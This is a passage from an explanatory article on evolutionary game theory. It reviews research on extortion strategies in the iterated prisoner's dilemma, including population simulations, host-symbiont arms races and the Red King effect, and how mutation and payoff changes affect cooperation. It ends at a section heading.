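Hilbe and colleagues work through an example with χ = 100 in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player can pay a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 0 and −1. WSLS earns 2 against itself and 0.01 against the extorter, while the extorter earns 1.13 against WSLS and 0 against itself. WSLS therefore does better than the extorter against either opponent. In a huge population of 40 percent WSLS players and 60 percent extorters, WSLS players average 0.81 and extorters 0.45. But in a population of five with the same proportions, the two WSLS players average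 0.51 and the three extorters 0.57.

The order changes because players do not play against themselves. In the group of five, each WSLS player has only one other WSLS player to cooperate with, while each extorter has two WSLS players to exploit.

### Simulations with 2 to 100 players

Scores alone don't determine which strategies a population will have, because chance also affects who reproduces and mutation keeps introducing new strategies. Hilbe and colleagues therefore simulated evolution among all memory-one strategies, again in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. In their model, strategies spread by imitation instead of through births and deaths. A randomly chosen player compares its average score with another player's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy that player's strategy.

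In each run, Hilbe and colleagues introduced ten million mutants, one at a time. Each mutant had four randomly chosen cooperation probabilities, and either took over the population or disappeared before the next one arrived. The researchers then compared the time the population had spent close to an extortion strategy with the time expected if scores had no effect.

Selection favoured extorters in very small populations but disfavoured them in populations of more than about ten players. In populations of more than 20, over 98 percent of the strategies that held the population resembled win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). The average score rose with population size.

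To check why extorters succeeded in small populations, they reran the simulations and let players play against themselves. WSLS-like strategies then did well even in small populations, and extorters became negligible once the population exceeded five. This is good evidence that extorters succeed in small groups mainly because they don't have to play themselves, rather than because of some other effect of small numbers, such as greater randomness.

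The broad result also held for other benefits, other strengths of selection, and a model in which the whole population reproduces at once. The success of WSLS depends more on the payoffs. It resists AllD only if 2R > T + P, which in the donation game means b > 2c. With Axelrod's payoffs both sides equal 6, so WSLS is on the borderline. Hilbe and colleagues also compared well-known strategies with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and values of T from 3 to 5, and report that their main conclusions don't depend on the donation game.

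All of this concerns a single population. Hilbe and colleagues found much better prospects for extorters when players face only members of a separate population, where extorters never meet one another.

### How extorters help cooperation to evolve

Although extorters rarely last in a large population, they can affect which strategies it ends up with. A few WSLS mutants in a population of defectors will usually die out. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, WSLS loses half a point a round against each AllD player, and does better than AllD only when it makes up more than half the population. When Hilbe and colleagues allowed only these two strategies, defectors were more common at every population size.

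Adding an extorter with χ = 2 changed the outcome in larger populations:

1. While almost everyone defects, extorters and AllD players earn the same, so extorters can become common by chance.
2. A WSLS mutant that arrives among extorters earns about 0.42 points a round from each of them. The extorters earn twice as much from it, but nothing from one another.
3. With more than three players, WSLS therefore has the higher average score and can spread. Once it is common, neither AllD nor the extorter can invade.

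Extorters were not the most common strategy at any population size. TFT worked slightly better as a stepping stone because a few TFT players have an advantage over AllD when they cooperate with each other, while extorters have to rely on chance for the first step.

In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe and colleagues tested how important this route was by running simulations that rejected every mutant close to being an extorter. They took the idea from knock-out experiments, in which biologists disable a gene to find out what it does.

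Their model described each strategy by two numbers. The baseline payoff is what the strategy earns against itself, and the slope measures how the opponent's score changes as the player's own score rises. An extorter has a positive slope of 1/χ, since both scores rise together. AllD has a negative slope because it gains at its opponent's expense. Both have the mutual-defection payoff as their baseline.

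In a large population where offspring differ only slightly from their parents, the sign of the slope determines the direction of evolution. If the slope is positive, mutants with a higher baseline do better and the population evolves towards full cooperation, while a negative slope leads to mutual defection. A population of defectors can move from a negative slope to a positive one only by drifting through strategies that all earn the same as AllD, and the ones with a positive slope are extorters.

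Removing the extorters lowered the average score at every population size and made cooperation almost impossible to reach in large populations. Populations that could produce extorters therefore scored higher on average, even though extorters earn as little as possible against their own copies.

The size of this effect depends on the size of mutations. When the simulation allowed offspring to differ greatly from their parents, a population of defectors could switch to a cooperative strategy without passing through extortion. Extorters matter most as an intermediate stage when mutations are small.

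Cooperation in this model can also break down. As long as everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators (AllC) earn the same as generous players, so they can become more common by chance. Defectors then exploit them, and the population may return to defection.

### Why generous strategies replace extorters

ZDGTFT-2 had won a tournament against a fixed set of opponents. A year later, *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) examined whether such strategies could also spread through a population and stay established. Stewart and Plotkin started with populations of 100 extorters and allowed them to mutate into any other ZD strategy. On average, the populations moved steadily from extortion to generosity.

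A generous strategy enforces

s_X − R = χ(s_Y − R)

with χ greater than 1, so a larger χ means more generosity. (Stewart and Plotkin use the inverse of χ.)

When a generous strategy with χ = 1.5 plays an extorter with χ = 3 under Axelrod's payoffs, the only scores that satisfy both players' relations are 9/7 for the generous player and 13/7 for the extorter.

| Player | Against a generous player | Against an extorter |
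|---|---|---|
| Generous | 3.00 | 1.29 |
| Extorter | 1.86 | 1.00 |

The generous player loses its match with the extorter by more than half a point a round. But it scores higher against extorters than another extorter would, and far higher against other generous players. In a population of ten where fitness equals total score, a single generous player among extorters has about a 24 percent chance of taking over, compared with 10 percent for a neutral strategy. A single extorter among generous players takes over about 1 time in 70.

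Stewart and Plotkin proved a more general result for weak selection, where scores have only a small effect on reproduction. They call a resident strategy robust if no mutant has a better than 1/N chance of replacing it. A generous ZD strategy is robust against every possible strategy, including those with longer memories, exactly when

χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

The limit is 1.73 for ten players and 1.97 for a hundred, and approaches 2 as the population grows. ZDGTFT-2, with χ = 2, is therefore slightly too generous for any finite population. In a population of more than two, selection can replace extorters, and any other ZD strategy that does not cooperate fully with its own copies, with one of the robust generous strategies.

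The limit on χ helps explain why generosity can survive. A generous player that meets a defector loses some of its own score, but it also keeps the defector's score below the payoff for mutual cooperation. A mutant therefore can't do better against the residents than they do against each other. If the residents were much more generous, defecting would lower the mutant's score too little, and the mutant could benefit from the larger loss it inflicts on them. This matters more in small populations, where a single mutant affects a larger share of each resident's matches.

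Stewart and Plotkin then allowed all memory-one strategies, not just ZD ones. All but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance, and less time than expected near extorters. In very small populations, extorters were common and generous players were rare. Generous strategies also outperformed WSLS in some conditions, especially when mutations were fairly frequent.

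These results assume a particular game. *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014) reports that Stewart and Plotkin later made the game more flexible and found that selfish strategies could then do better.

### Populations of a thousand and more

The 2013 simulations of evolution among all memory-one strategies generally had no more than about 100 players. In August 2026, Nowak's *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* extended such simulations to populations of up to 100,000. To make this feasible, each player met only about two random opponents per generation instead of the whole population.

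With 100 players and rare mutation, average scores stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas, including most donation games. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1 percent, memory-one populations reached the maximum average score in every prisoner's dilemma that Nowak tried. In the donation game, populations of 1,000 or more still cooperated at high rates when the cost of cooperating was 99.7 percent of the benefit.

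The average scores in Nowak's large populations were too high for those populations to have consisted mainly of extorters. The low average scores with 100 players don't by themselves show whether extorters or AllD players were present, because a population of either earns the same.

The way mutation produced new strategies also affected the result. Nowak made mutants likely to have cooperation probabilities close to 0 or 1, where most of the successful strategies are. When he drew the probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, as the 2013 studies had done, few games reached the maximum. A large population gives selection more chance to favour cooperative strategies, but only once mutation has produced them.

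Nowak also traced how cooperation breaks down in the donation game. Reciprocating players gradually become too lenient by chance, much as in the model of Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, until defectors can exploit them. In populations of 500 or more, frequent mutation maintained a greater variety of cooperative strategies, which slowed this drift towards unconditional cooperation (AllC).

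## 2013: arms races between two populations

Extorters score poorly against one another, but that doesn't matter if the two players in every match come from different populations. Hilbe and colleagues gave as examples buyers and sellers, rulers and subjects, and a host species and its symbionts (here, smaller organisms that live inside the host). An extorting host plays only symbionts, so it never meets another extorting host, however common they become.

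Separate populations aren't enough to make extortion last. Once an extorter's partners have evolved to cooperate unconditionally (AllC), unconditional defection (AllD) earns more from them than extortion does. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a host with an extortion factor of 10 averages 2.58 points a round against an AllC symbiont, which averages 0.26. An AllD host would get 3 points and the symbiont −1. AllD therefore spreads among the hosts, the cooperative symbionts die out, and both sides end up with 0. Hilbe and colleagues argued that extortion can last only if the extorters' population evolves much more slowly than the other one.

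### Forty hosts and 800 symbionts

To test this, they adapted a model from *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions* (Damore and Gore, 2011). The model had 40 hosts, each with its own group of 20 symbionts. Each host played the repeated donation game with its symbionts, and every individual began as an unconditional cooperator.

Individuals with higher scores were more likely to reproduce, and each offspring replaced a random member of its own species. Offspring inherited their parent's four probabilities of cooperating, but in 5 percent of births a mutation changed one of them by a small random amount (standard deviation 0.05). Strategies could therefore change only gradually, whereas a mutant in the group's single-population simulations could have any memory-one strategy.

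A symbiont's offspring stayed with the same host. A newborn host took its symbionts from other hosts, so it did not inherit the ones that had adapted to its parent. A newborn defector could therefore exploit symbionts that had evolved to cooperate with other hosts, until they adapted to the defector.

Hilbe and colleagues ran the model for 2,000 host generations at two relative evolutionary rates. At a rate of 1, both species evolved at the same speed. At a rate of 200, the symbionts went through 200 generations for each host generation.

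| | Equal speeds | Symbionts 200 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Mutant symbionts born in each host per host generation, on average | 1 | 200 |
| Early in the run | Both species begin to defect | Symbionts defect and their scores rise |
| Hosts at the end | Close to AllD | Extorters, averaging more than 2 points a round |
| Symbionts at the end | Close to AllD | Cooperative, averaging slightly more than 0 |

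Full cooperation would have given each side 2 points a round. The fast symbionts earned more than that at first, since a defector gets 3 points from an unconditional cooperator, but they finished far below it. By the end, the hosts' average gain was more than ten times the symbionts'. In an earlier version of the study, *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) put the hosts' share of the total at over 90 percent.

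The two runs differed only in speed, so the hosts' advantage can't have come simply from each host having many symbionts. But Hilbe and colleagues showed one typical run at each speed, and a factor of 200 is a large difference, so their results don't establish how much slower the hosts need to be.

### Slow change as commitment

A host that switches from extortion to AllD gains 0.42 points a round for as long as its symbionts keep cooperating. At equal speeds, its group of symbionts produces only about one mutant in a host generation, so the host has probably reproduced before its partners respond. When the symbionts are 200 times faster, they have time to adapt to the host they live in. A defecting host soon has defecting symbionts and earns nothing, while its extorting neighbours still earn 2.58. (Mutations in the model are too small for a host to make this switch in one step, but a gradual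 change towards AllD faces the same problem.)

Selection among the hosts therefore favours strategies that do well against symbionts that have already adapted to them. Damore and Gore described this as equivalent to a game in which the host moves first and the symbionts reply. Moving first helps the host when the symbionts can reply with cooperation that benefits both sides. In a purely antagonistic game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is a disadvantage because the symbionts can exploit the host's move.

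The hosts begin as cooperators and acquire extortion by mutation and selection. Their advantage is that they change too slowly for a symbiont to benefit from waiting for better terms. The 2012 version of the study described the successful hosts as "pigheaded", although no host in the model decides to hold firm.

### How little a host can give

Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, had found much the same result eight years before Press and Dyson described extortion. In their model, cooperation ranges from 0 to 1. A symbiont that cooperates at level s loses cs and gives its host bs. The host's level of cooperation in response rises linearly from H₀, when the symbiont gives nothing, to H₁, when it cooperates fully.

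If the symbiont raises s by a small amount, its cost rises by c times that amount and its benefit from the host by b(H₁ − H₀) times that amount. More cooperation therefore pays whenever

H₁ − H₀ > c/b.

When the host meets this condition, its symbionts evolve towards full cooperation, and when it doesn't, they evolve towards none. The host does best by giving nothing to defectors and only slightly more than c/b to full cooperators. Frean and Abraham called this strategy the miser. With b = 4, c = 1 and H₀ = 0, the payoffs after the symbionts have adapted are as follows:

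| Host's response to full cooperation (H₁) | Host's payoff from each symbiont | Symbiont's payoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 18.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | none |

The first row is equivalent to tit for tat, and the next two are extortion strategies. When H₀ is 0, the ratio of the two payoffs stays the same at every level of symbiont cooperation, which is what an extortion factor means. The miser is an extorter with a very large χ. When H₁ drops from 0.3 to 0.2, the host falls below the threshold of 1/4 and loses everything.

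Frean and Abraham then simulated 100 hosts with 25 symbionts each, starting from random strategies. The symbionts went through 25 generations for each host replacement. After about 20 host generations, the symbionts' average payoff stayed below a tenth of the hosts'. Occasionally a mutation made a host so miserly that its symbionts stopped cooperating, and selection removed that host.

The hosts had to respond to each symbiont individually. When they responded only to the average cooperation of their whole group of symbionts, both sides soon defected. In that case, a symbiont that cooperated bore the full loss itself but shared the reward with every other symbiont in the host.

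### Could the symbionts refuse?

The symbionts in both simulations could evolve conditional strategies of their own, but Frean and Abraham found that allowing this made little difference. This suggests that the hosts' success does not depend on the symbionts being unable to resist.

Refusal fails because symbionts in the same host compete with each other. Suppose one symbiont plays TFT against a host with χ = 10, while the others always cooperate. Its match with the host ends in mutual defection, so it earns 0 while the cooperators earn 0.26, and selection within the host removes it. If every symbiont in the host refused for long enough, selection might favour less demanding hosts. But that would take many symbiont generations, and the benefit would go to whichever symbionts were alive by then, including the descendants of those that had given in.

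A player who understood the situation could hold out for better terms, but a population under natural selection cannot similarly accept a loss now for a gain 200 generations later. To refuse successfully, the fast-evolving population would need something that keeps it from adapting to the extorter, such as a rule that rewards refusal immediately.

Symbionts could also resist by leaving, but in both models they stay in their hosts, apart from transfers when a new host is born. Frean and Abraham expected hosts to be less miserly if symbionts could leave, and compared such symbionts to employees who can look for another employer. They also noted that the ability to leave would favour hosts that make leaving difficult. Legumes, for example, wall in the nitrogen-fixing bacteria in their root nodules, though this may simply help the plant absorb the nitrogen.

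### The Red King effect

Hilbe and colleagues called their result an example of the Red King effect. The name plays on the Red Queen effect, which is named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A predator that evolves too slowly falls behind its prey and goes hungry (University of Washington, *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand*, 2002). Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King effect*, found that when two species both benefit from their relationship, the more slowly evolving one is likely to get the larger share.

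Their model used a different game from the prisoner's dilemma. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, restated it as a game in which each individual is either generous or selfish. If at least one of the two partners is generous, each receives a benefit of 2, and the generous partners share a cost of 1.

| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
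| **Generous** | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Selfish** | 2 | 0 |

An individual does better by being selfish toward a generous partner and generous toward a selfish one. One species therefore ends up entirely generous, with a payoff of 1, and the other entirely selfish, with a payoff of 2. Either species can become the selfish one.

Selfish individuals do better than generous ones in one species whenever more than two thirds of the other species is generous. Suppose both species start with 30 percent generous individuals. Generous individuals do better in both, but the species that evolves faster becomes generous first. Once more than two thirds of its members are generous, selfish individuals do better in the slower species, which then gets the better outcome. If both species start at 90 percent, the faster one becomes selfish first and gets the better outcome.

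The slower species has an advantage because more starting points lie below the two-thirds threshold than above it. If the difference in speed is extreme, the slower species gets the better outcome from exactly two thirds of all starting points, compared with half when the speeds are equal.

Gokhale and Traulsen found that the advantage can reverse in larger groups. When 20 individuals interact at once, a single generous one can still produce the benefit for everyone, so selfishness pays once more than about 6 percent of individuals are generous, down from 67 percent. In groups of this size, most starting points favoured the faster species when the other evolved eight times more slowly. Gao, Li and Wang found in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (2015) that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also change which side has the advantage.

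Evolutionary speed affects the outcome differently in the extortion simulations than in Bergstrom and Lachmann's game, where it changes which of two stable outcomes the species reach from a given starting point. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, hosts can make a symbiont's payoff depend on how it plays, so they can give it a new reason to cooperate. The same side wins in both cases, but a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

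### Different ways to be slow

A population can evolve slowly because its generations are long, mutations are rare, the population is small or selection is weak. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (2017), Veller, Hayward and colleagues tested these causes separately.

Bergstrom and Lachmann studied a game in which two species have to divide two tasks, and each prefers a different division. Each species can insist on its preferred task or yield. If one insists and the other yields, the one that insists gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing, and if both yield, each gets k, a number below 2. In their analysis of very large populations, slow evolution is an advantage if k is above 1 and a disadvantage if k is below 1.

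Veller and colleagues found similar results over 50 generations, but these often reversed over the long run. For small k, the population under weaker selection, or the smaller population, did better. Long generations and low mutation rates made almost no difference unless mutation was frequent.

The reversal happens because chance occasionally lets a harmful mutation take over a finite population. Suppose it is worse for both species to insist than for both to yield, and one species is stuck with the task it doesn't want. To escape, its members have to start insisting, even though this temporarily reduces their payoff from 1 to 0. This is more likely if selection against the change is weak. Once they insist, the other species does better by yielding.

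With 100 individuals in each population and k = 0.8, raising one population's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16 reduced the time it spent in its preferred arrangement, relative to the other, by 30 percent. Varying generation times and mutation rates over ten orders of magnitude had a smaller effect. But when populations are large and selection is strong, switching between arrangements can take so long that only the short-run results matter.

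These findings do not overturn the extortion result, since the players in this game could not use conditional strategies. But Hilbe and colleagues varied only the number of symbiont generations per host generation, so their simulation doesn't show whether hosts that evolved slowly for another reason, such as weak selection, would also become extorters.

### Evidence from nature

Some real partnerships look one-sided. Frean and Abraham pointed out that most nitrogen-fixing bacteria reproduce well in the soil but hardly at all inside a legume's root nodules. The single-celled algae that live in corals give up most of what they make by photosynthesis and reproduce more slowly than they would outside. The model could explain such cases, but they don't test it, because nobody has shown that the hosts use anything like an extortion strategy.

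Measurements of evolutionary rates don't settle the question either. In *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, Rubin and Moreau (2016) compared three ant species that depend on a partnership with plants to four related species that don't. The genomes of the three partner species had evolved faster, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the Red King effect. Veller and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about evolutionary rates from models like theirs, because slow evolution could help a whole population while natural selection within it still favoured individuals that reproduce quickly.

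### The arms race over recognition

A host never has to work out whether its partner is another extorting host. Hilbe and colleagues compared this to having a free tag that nobody can fake. Extorters in a single population would need a tag to cooperate with each other while extorting everyone else.

Adami and Hintze examined this possibility with their ZD strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points. With a tag, its players earn 3 points from each other instead of 2. Against AllD they earn 0.75 while AllD gets 2, and two AllD players get 1 each. If x is the tagged players' share of a large population, they do better than AllD when

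3x + 0.75(1 − x) > 2x + (1 − x),

which means x > 0.2. Below 20 percent they die out, and above it they take over.

The opponents can also learn to recognise their own kind. Adami and Hintze considered a conditional defector, which cooperates with other conditional defectors and defects against everyone else. Conditional defectors earn 3 points from each other instead of 1, so the tagged players must make up more than 69 percent of the population to win.

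That example uses a strategy that fixes the opponent's score, not an extorter. The same calculation for a tagged extorter with χ = 3, using Axelrod's payoffs, gives somewhat lower thresholds:

| Opponent | Share needed by tagged players that hold opponents to 2 points | Share needed by tagged χ = 3 extorters |
|---|---|---|
| AllD | 20% | Any |
| WSLS | 35% | 29% |
| Conditional defector | 69% | 50% |

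Tagged extorters can invade a population of AllD from any starting share because they earn the same as AllD against defectors and more against each other. Once they are common, none of the three opponents in the table can invade them.

An opponent can exploit extorters by copying their tag and always defecting. Extorters cooperate with this mimic, so it gets 5 points a round and they get 0. Two extorters get 3 points each, and two mimics get 1 each. If extorters make up a share x of the population, they average 3x points and the mimics average 5x + (1 − x), which is higher for every x. The extorters then have to change to a new tag, and the mimics can evolve to copy that one too.

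A player could also identify its own kind from a sequence of moves, but it would have to remember more than one round to follow a long signal. Although a longer memory gives no advantage in a single match against a memory-one player, Adami and Hintze pointed out that in a population it could help players avoid exploiting their own kind. Such signals would not end the arms race, because a mimic could evolve to make the same moves and then defect.

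Adami and Hintze calculated the two thresholds for their own strategy. They expected exploited players to respond later in the race by imitating the signal or developing longer memories of their own, but they did not simulate these stages.

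## 2010 to 2026: mutation and changing environments

An extorter does well only while it has opponents to exploit, and selection tends to remove those opponents. Mutation keeps producing new strategies, some of them easy to exploit, and a sudden change in the game (a shock) can leave a whole population badly adapted. Both might help extorters, but only if they supply many exploitable opponents and extorters gain more from them than their rivals do, especially AllD.

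### How many victims an extorter needs

The earlier scores for a χ = 3 extorter give a rough idea of the numbers. As an illustration, take a large population of AllC and TFT players, who all cooperate and earn 3 points a round. A rare extorter earns 3.73 points against AllC and 1 against TFT. If AllC players make up a share x of its opponents, it outscores the residents when

3.73x + (1 − x) > 3,

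which means that x must exceed about 73 percent. If the other residents play WSLS, against which the extorter earns 2.36, it needs about 47 percent.

| Other residents | AllC share that a rare χ = 3 extorter needs | AllC share that a rare AllD player needs |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 73% | 50% |
| WSLS | 47% | Any |

AllD needs fewer victims because it earns 5 points from AllC and 3 from WSLS. Raising the extortion factor χ doesn't close the gap. When the other residents play TFT, the extorter's threshold is 0.6 + 0.4/χ, so it never falls below 60 percent.

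Mutation alone can't produce this many victims. Even if 5 percent of newborns were mutants and all of them played AllC, the other victims would have to come from chance or selection. AllC can spread by chance while everyone cooperates, because it then earns as much as TFT. But mutation also introduces defectors. An AllC player earns 1 point less than a TFT player against AllD, and 0.91 points more against a χ = 3 extorter. AllC therefore does better than TFT only if there are more than 11 extorters for every 10 AllD players.

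### Mutation in populations with extorters

In the 2012 version of their study, Hilbe and colleagues compared two mutation rates in the donation game, with b = 3, c = 1 and an extorter with χ = 2. In one case, mutations were very rare. In the other, a player adopted a random strategy with probability 0.05 at each step, so several strategies could be present at once.

Even at the higher rate, extorters were still never the most common strategy and served only as an intermediate step in the shift from AllD to WSLS. Also adding AllC, the easiest strategy to extort, hardly changed the balance between the strategies.

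This result is the most direct evidence against the idea that mutation helps extorters by supplying victims, but the supply tested was modest. With four or five strategies to choose from and a mutation rate of 0.05, a player has only about a 1 percent chance of mutating into AllC at each step.

*Unbending* strategies lower an extorter's payoff when it demands more. In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), rare mutations kept reintroducing AllC, an extorter and one unbending strategy into a population where players competed with their neighbours. Each strategy would have averaged a third of the population if scores had made no difference, but extorters ended up below a third and the other two above it. Because the unbending strategy resists extortion, the result doesn't isolate the effect of supplying extorters with victims.

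### How mutation tips populations towards defection

Two years before Press and Dyson described extortion, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) showed in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* that the mutation rate can determine whether a population cooperates. They placed 1,024 players on a 32-by-32 grid. In each update, every player made one move against each of its eight neighbours, and moves were scored using Axelrod's payoffs. Five genes set a player's probability of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes. A mutated gene took a new random value between 0 and 1.

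After each update, a fixed percentage of players died, and higher-scoring players were more likely to produce the replacements. Low mutation and replacement rates led to cooperation, while high rates led to defection. When 1 percent of players died per update, the tipping point was a mutation rate of about 2.5 percent per gene if parents had to be neighbours of the player they replaced, and about 1.5 percent if they could come from anywhere. Each player had five genes, so about 12 percent of newborns carried at least one mutation at the first rate and about 7 percent at the second.

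Iliopoulos and colleagues attributed the switch to uncertainty. Conditional cooperation works when a player can predict its opponents' responses from past experience. Mutation makes opponents less predictable, and faster replacement shortens matches, leaving less time to benefit from cooperation. Letting players remember two rounds instead of one raised the tipping point. When the researchers abruptly switched the mutation rate during a run between values that favoured cooperation and values that favoured defection, the population soon followed each change.

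The genes could produce extorters, but the study did not measure extortion. The cooperative strategy that evolved on the grid at low rates was certainly not an extorter, because it cooperated 45 percent of the time after mutual defection, when an extorter never does. It still exploited weak opponents, cooperating only 32 percent of the time after a round in which it had defected and its opponent had cooperated.

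More mutation can increase cooperation. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, simulated 100 players in the donation game. Each strategy consisted of two probabilities, one for cooperating after the opponent cooperated and one for cooperating after it defected. When mutation was very rare, the population cooperated little if the cost of cooperating was more than half the benefit. Mutation rates of 1 to 3 percent produced much more cooperation. At rates above roughly 10 percent, defection took over, much as in the 2010 study.

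Mutation helped cooperation in two ways. It kept introducing generous TFT players into populations of defectors until there were enough to benefit from one another. In cooperative populations, it kept introducing a few defectors, which exploited AllC more than they exploited generous TFT and so prevented AllC from spreading by chance.

The places where these populations spent their time also suggest that extorters did poorly. Hilbe and colleagues had shown that an extorter of this two-number kind has q = 0 and

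p = (b + χc)/(c + χb),

which lies between c/b and 1. When the cost is half the benefit, a χ = 3 extorter has p = 5/7, or about 0.71. The populations spent most of their time near two other groups:

- defectors with q = 0 and p no higher than 0.5
- generous TFT players with p = 1 and q no higher than 0.5

A player in the first group reciprocates too little to make cooperation worthwhile for its opponent, so both end up defecting and the player doesn't get a large share of a surplus. Extorters fall between the two groups, although those with a very large χ come close to the first. Tkadlec and colleagues did not report extorters separately, so this is an inference from the areas that selection favoured.

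### Random mutants and small changes

The kind of mutants that appear matters as much as their number. In *When and How Does Mutation-Generated Variation Promote the Evolution of Cooperation?*, Spichtig and Egas (2019) separated the direct effect of new mutants on other players' scores from the later effect of the mutants' descendants. Their model allowed only deterministic strategies, so it had no extorters.

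If every such strategy is equally likely to arise, new mutants as a group behave as if they were tossing coins. Whatever their opponent has done, half of them cooperate next. Rewards and punishments can't change that, so AllD earns the most from them. With Axelrod's payoffs, AllD averages 3 points a round against a player that tosses a coin. The χ = 3 extorter would average only 2.56, because it cooperates in 7/24 of the rounds without getting any extra cooperation in return. The same would apply in a tournament that kept adding random players, as a later one with language models did. (Memory-one mutants with fixed probabilities do respond to their opponents, so the result doesn't apply exactly to them.)

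A narrower set of mutants can reward cooperation. In a ten-round game, for example, mutants might play TFT for anywhere from zero to ten rounds and then defect. If all eleven versions are equally likely, the one that does best against new mutants plays TFT for eight rounds. A player has a reason to cooperate with these mutants because they reciprocate, which is not true of victims who cooperate regardless.

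Spichtig and Egas also found some support for the idea. Cooperation sometimes increased even though AllD earned the most from new mutants. The successful strategies exploited other players' willingness to cooperate rather than establishing steady reciprocity. Mutation can therefore favour subtler exploitation than AllD, but these cases do not show that it favours a fixed extortionate split.

Many simulations assume that a mutation can produce any strategy with equal probability. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replaced this assumption with other plausible mutation patterns and found less cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their study appeared shortly before the theorem on extortion and did not test extorters.

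Mutation also changes the extorters themselves. A wholly random mutant is almost never an extorter, even if its parent was one. Adami and Hintze tested a ZD strategy that was not an extorter, and mutation changed it too. At a mutation rate of 1 percent per gene, it had evolved into a different strategy within about 500 generations.

Small mutations keep offspring close to their parents, but this doesn't protect extorters in a large single population either. Suppose the χ = 3 extorter has a mutant offspring that cooperates 5 percent of the time after mutual defection and is otherwise identical. In a long match, the average scores are:

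| Player | Against an extorter | Against the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Extorter | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Mutant | 1.14 | 1.47 |

The extorter outscores the mutant when they play each other, but against an extorter or a mutant, the mutant scores higher than an extorter would. A single mutant can therefore spread through the whole population. Two mutants do better together because one of them occasionally cooperates after mutual defection, which gives the other a chance to respond.

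This helps explain why extorters act as stepping stones to cooperation when mutations are small. In the host and symbiont simulations, by contrast, hosts remained extortionate despite frequent small mutations. Hosts never played one another, so a mutant host gained nothing from cooperating better with other hosts.

### When payoffs evolve along with strategies

All these simulations keep the payoffs fixed. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let mutations change either a player's strategy or its payoffs. They simulated populations of 100 players in a donation game that began with a benefit B of 3 and a cost C of 1. A larger benefit always came with a larger cost, and in their main example B = 1.25C + 1.75.

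| Cost (C) | Benefit (B) | Gain from mutual cooperation (B − C) | Benefit divided by cost (B/C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2.33 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 26.75 | 6.75 | 1.34 |

At first, most players cooperated with each other, so a mutant with higher stakes earned more and spread. But as the stakes rose, the benefit shrank relative to the cost. WSLS can resist defectors only while B is more than twice C, which in this example is no longer true once the cost passes 2.33. The range of cooperative strategies that could resist every mutant shrank and the range of defecting ones grew, until defectors took over. Average scores often fell, even though mutual cooperation would have earned players more than ever.

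The collapse also occurred when strategies changed only in small steps, but cooperation survived when mutations could raise the benefit without raising the cost. In another version, players could evolve to recover part of what they lost to defectors. Cooperation still collapsed at first, but the game then changed so that cooperating became the better reply to a defector, and most populations came to alternate between cooperation and defection.

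Mutants could have any memory-one strategy, so some must have been close to extortion. Stewart and Plotkin did not track them separately, but grouped all strategies that end up defecting against their own copies. One of their conditions for such a strategy to resist every mutant is

p_CD < 1 − (B/C)p_DC.

Substituting an extorter's probabilities reduces this condition to C² > B², whatever the extortion factor. No donation game satisfies it, because the benefit B is always larger than the cost C. Extorters are therefore never among the defectors that can hold a population, however much the payoffs evolve.

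### Fluctuating payoffs

Payoffs can also change for reasons unrelated to the players. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, analysed random fluctuations that affect everyone at once and are as likely to raise payoffs as to lower them. Each player in their model either always cooperates or always defects, so the model includes no extorters or other conditional strategies.

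If x is the share of cooperators, its rate of change is proportional to

x(1 − x)[π_C − π_D + (½ − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²].

Here π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and σ_C and σ_D measure how strongly those payoffs fluctuate. Without noise, defectors win because π_D is larger than π_C. The last term is positive when cooperators are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority, so noise favours the rarer type. If the two payoffs fluctuate differently enough, cooperators and defectors can coexist indefinitely.

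The fluctuations may have to be very large. In one of their examples, T = 8, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, and each payoff fluctuates in proportion to its size. At the selection strength they used, cooperators can invade a population of defectors only if the standard deviation of each payoff is at least about 4.5 times its average size. Stronger selection lowers this threshold. The noise has no effect when players update by comparing their score with one other player's, which is the rule that Hilbe and colleagues used. Whether noisy payoffs protect cooperation or help exploiters therefore depends on how strategies spread.

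### What a shock does to an extorter's control

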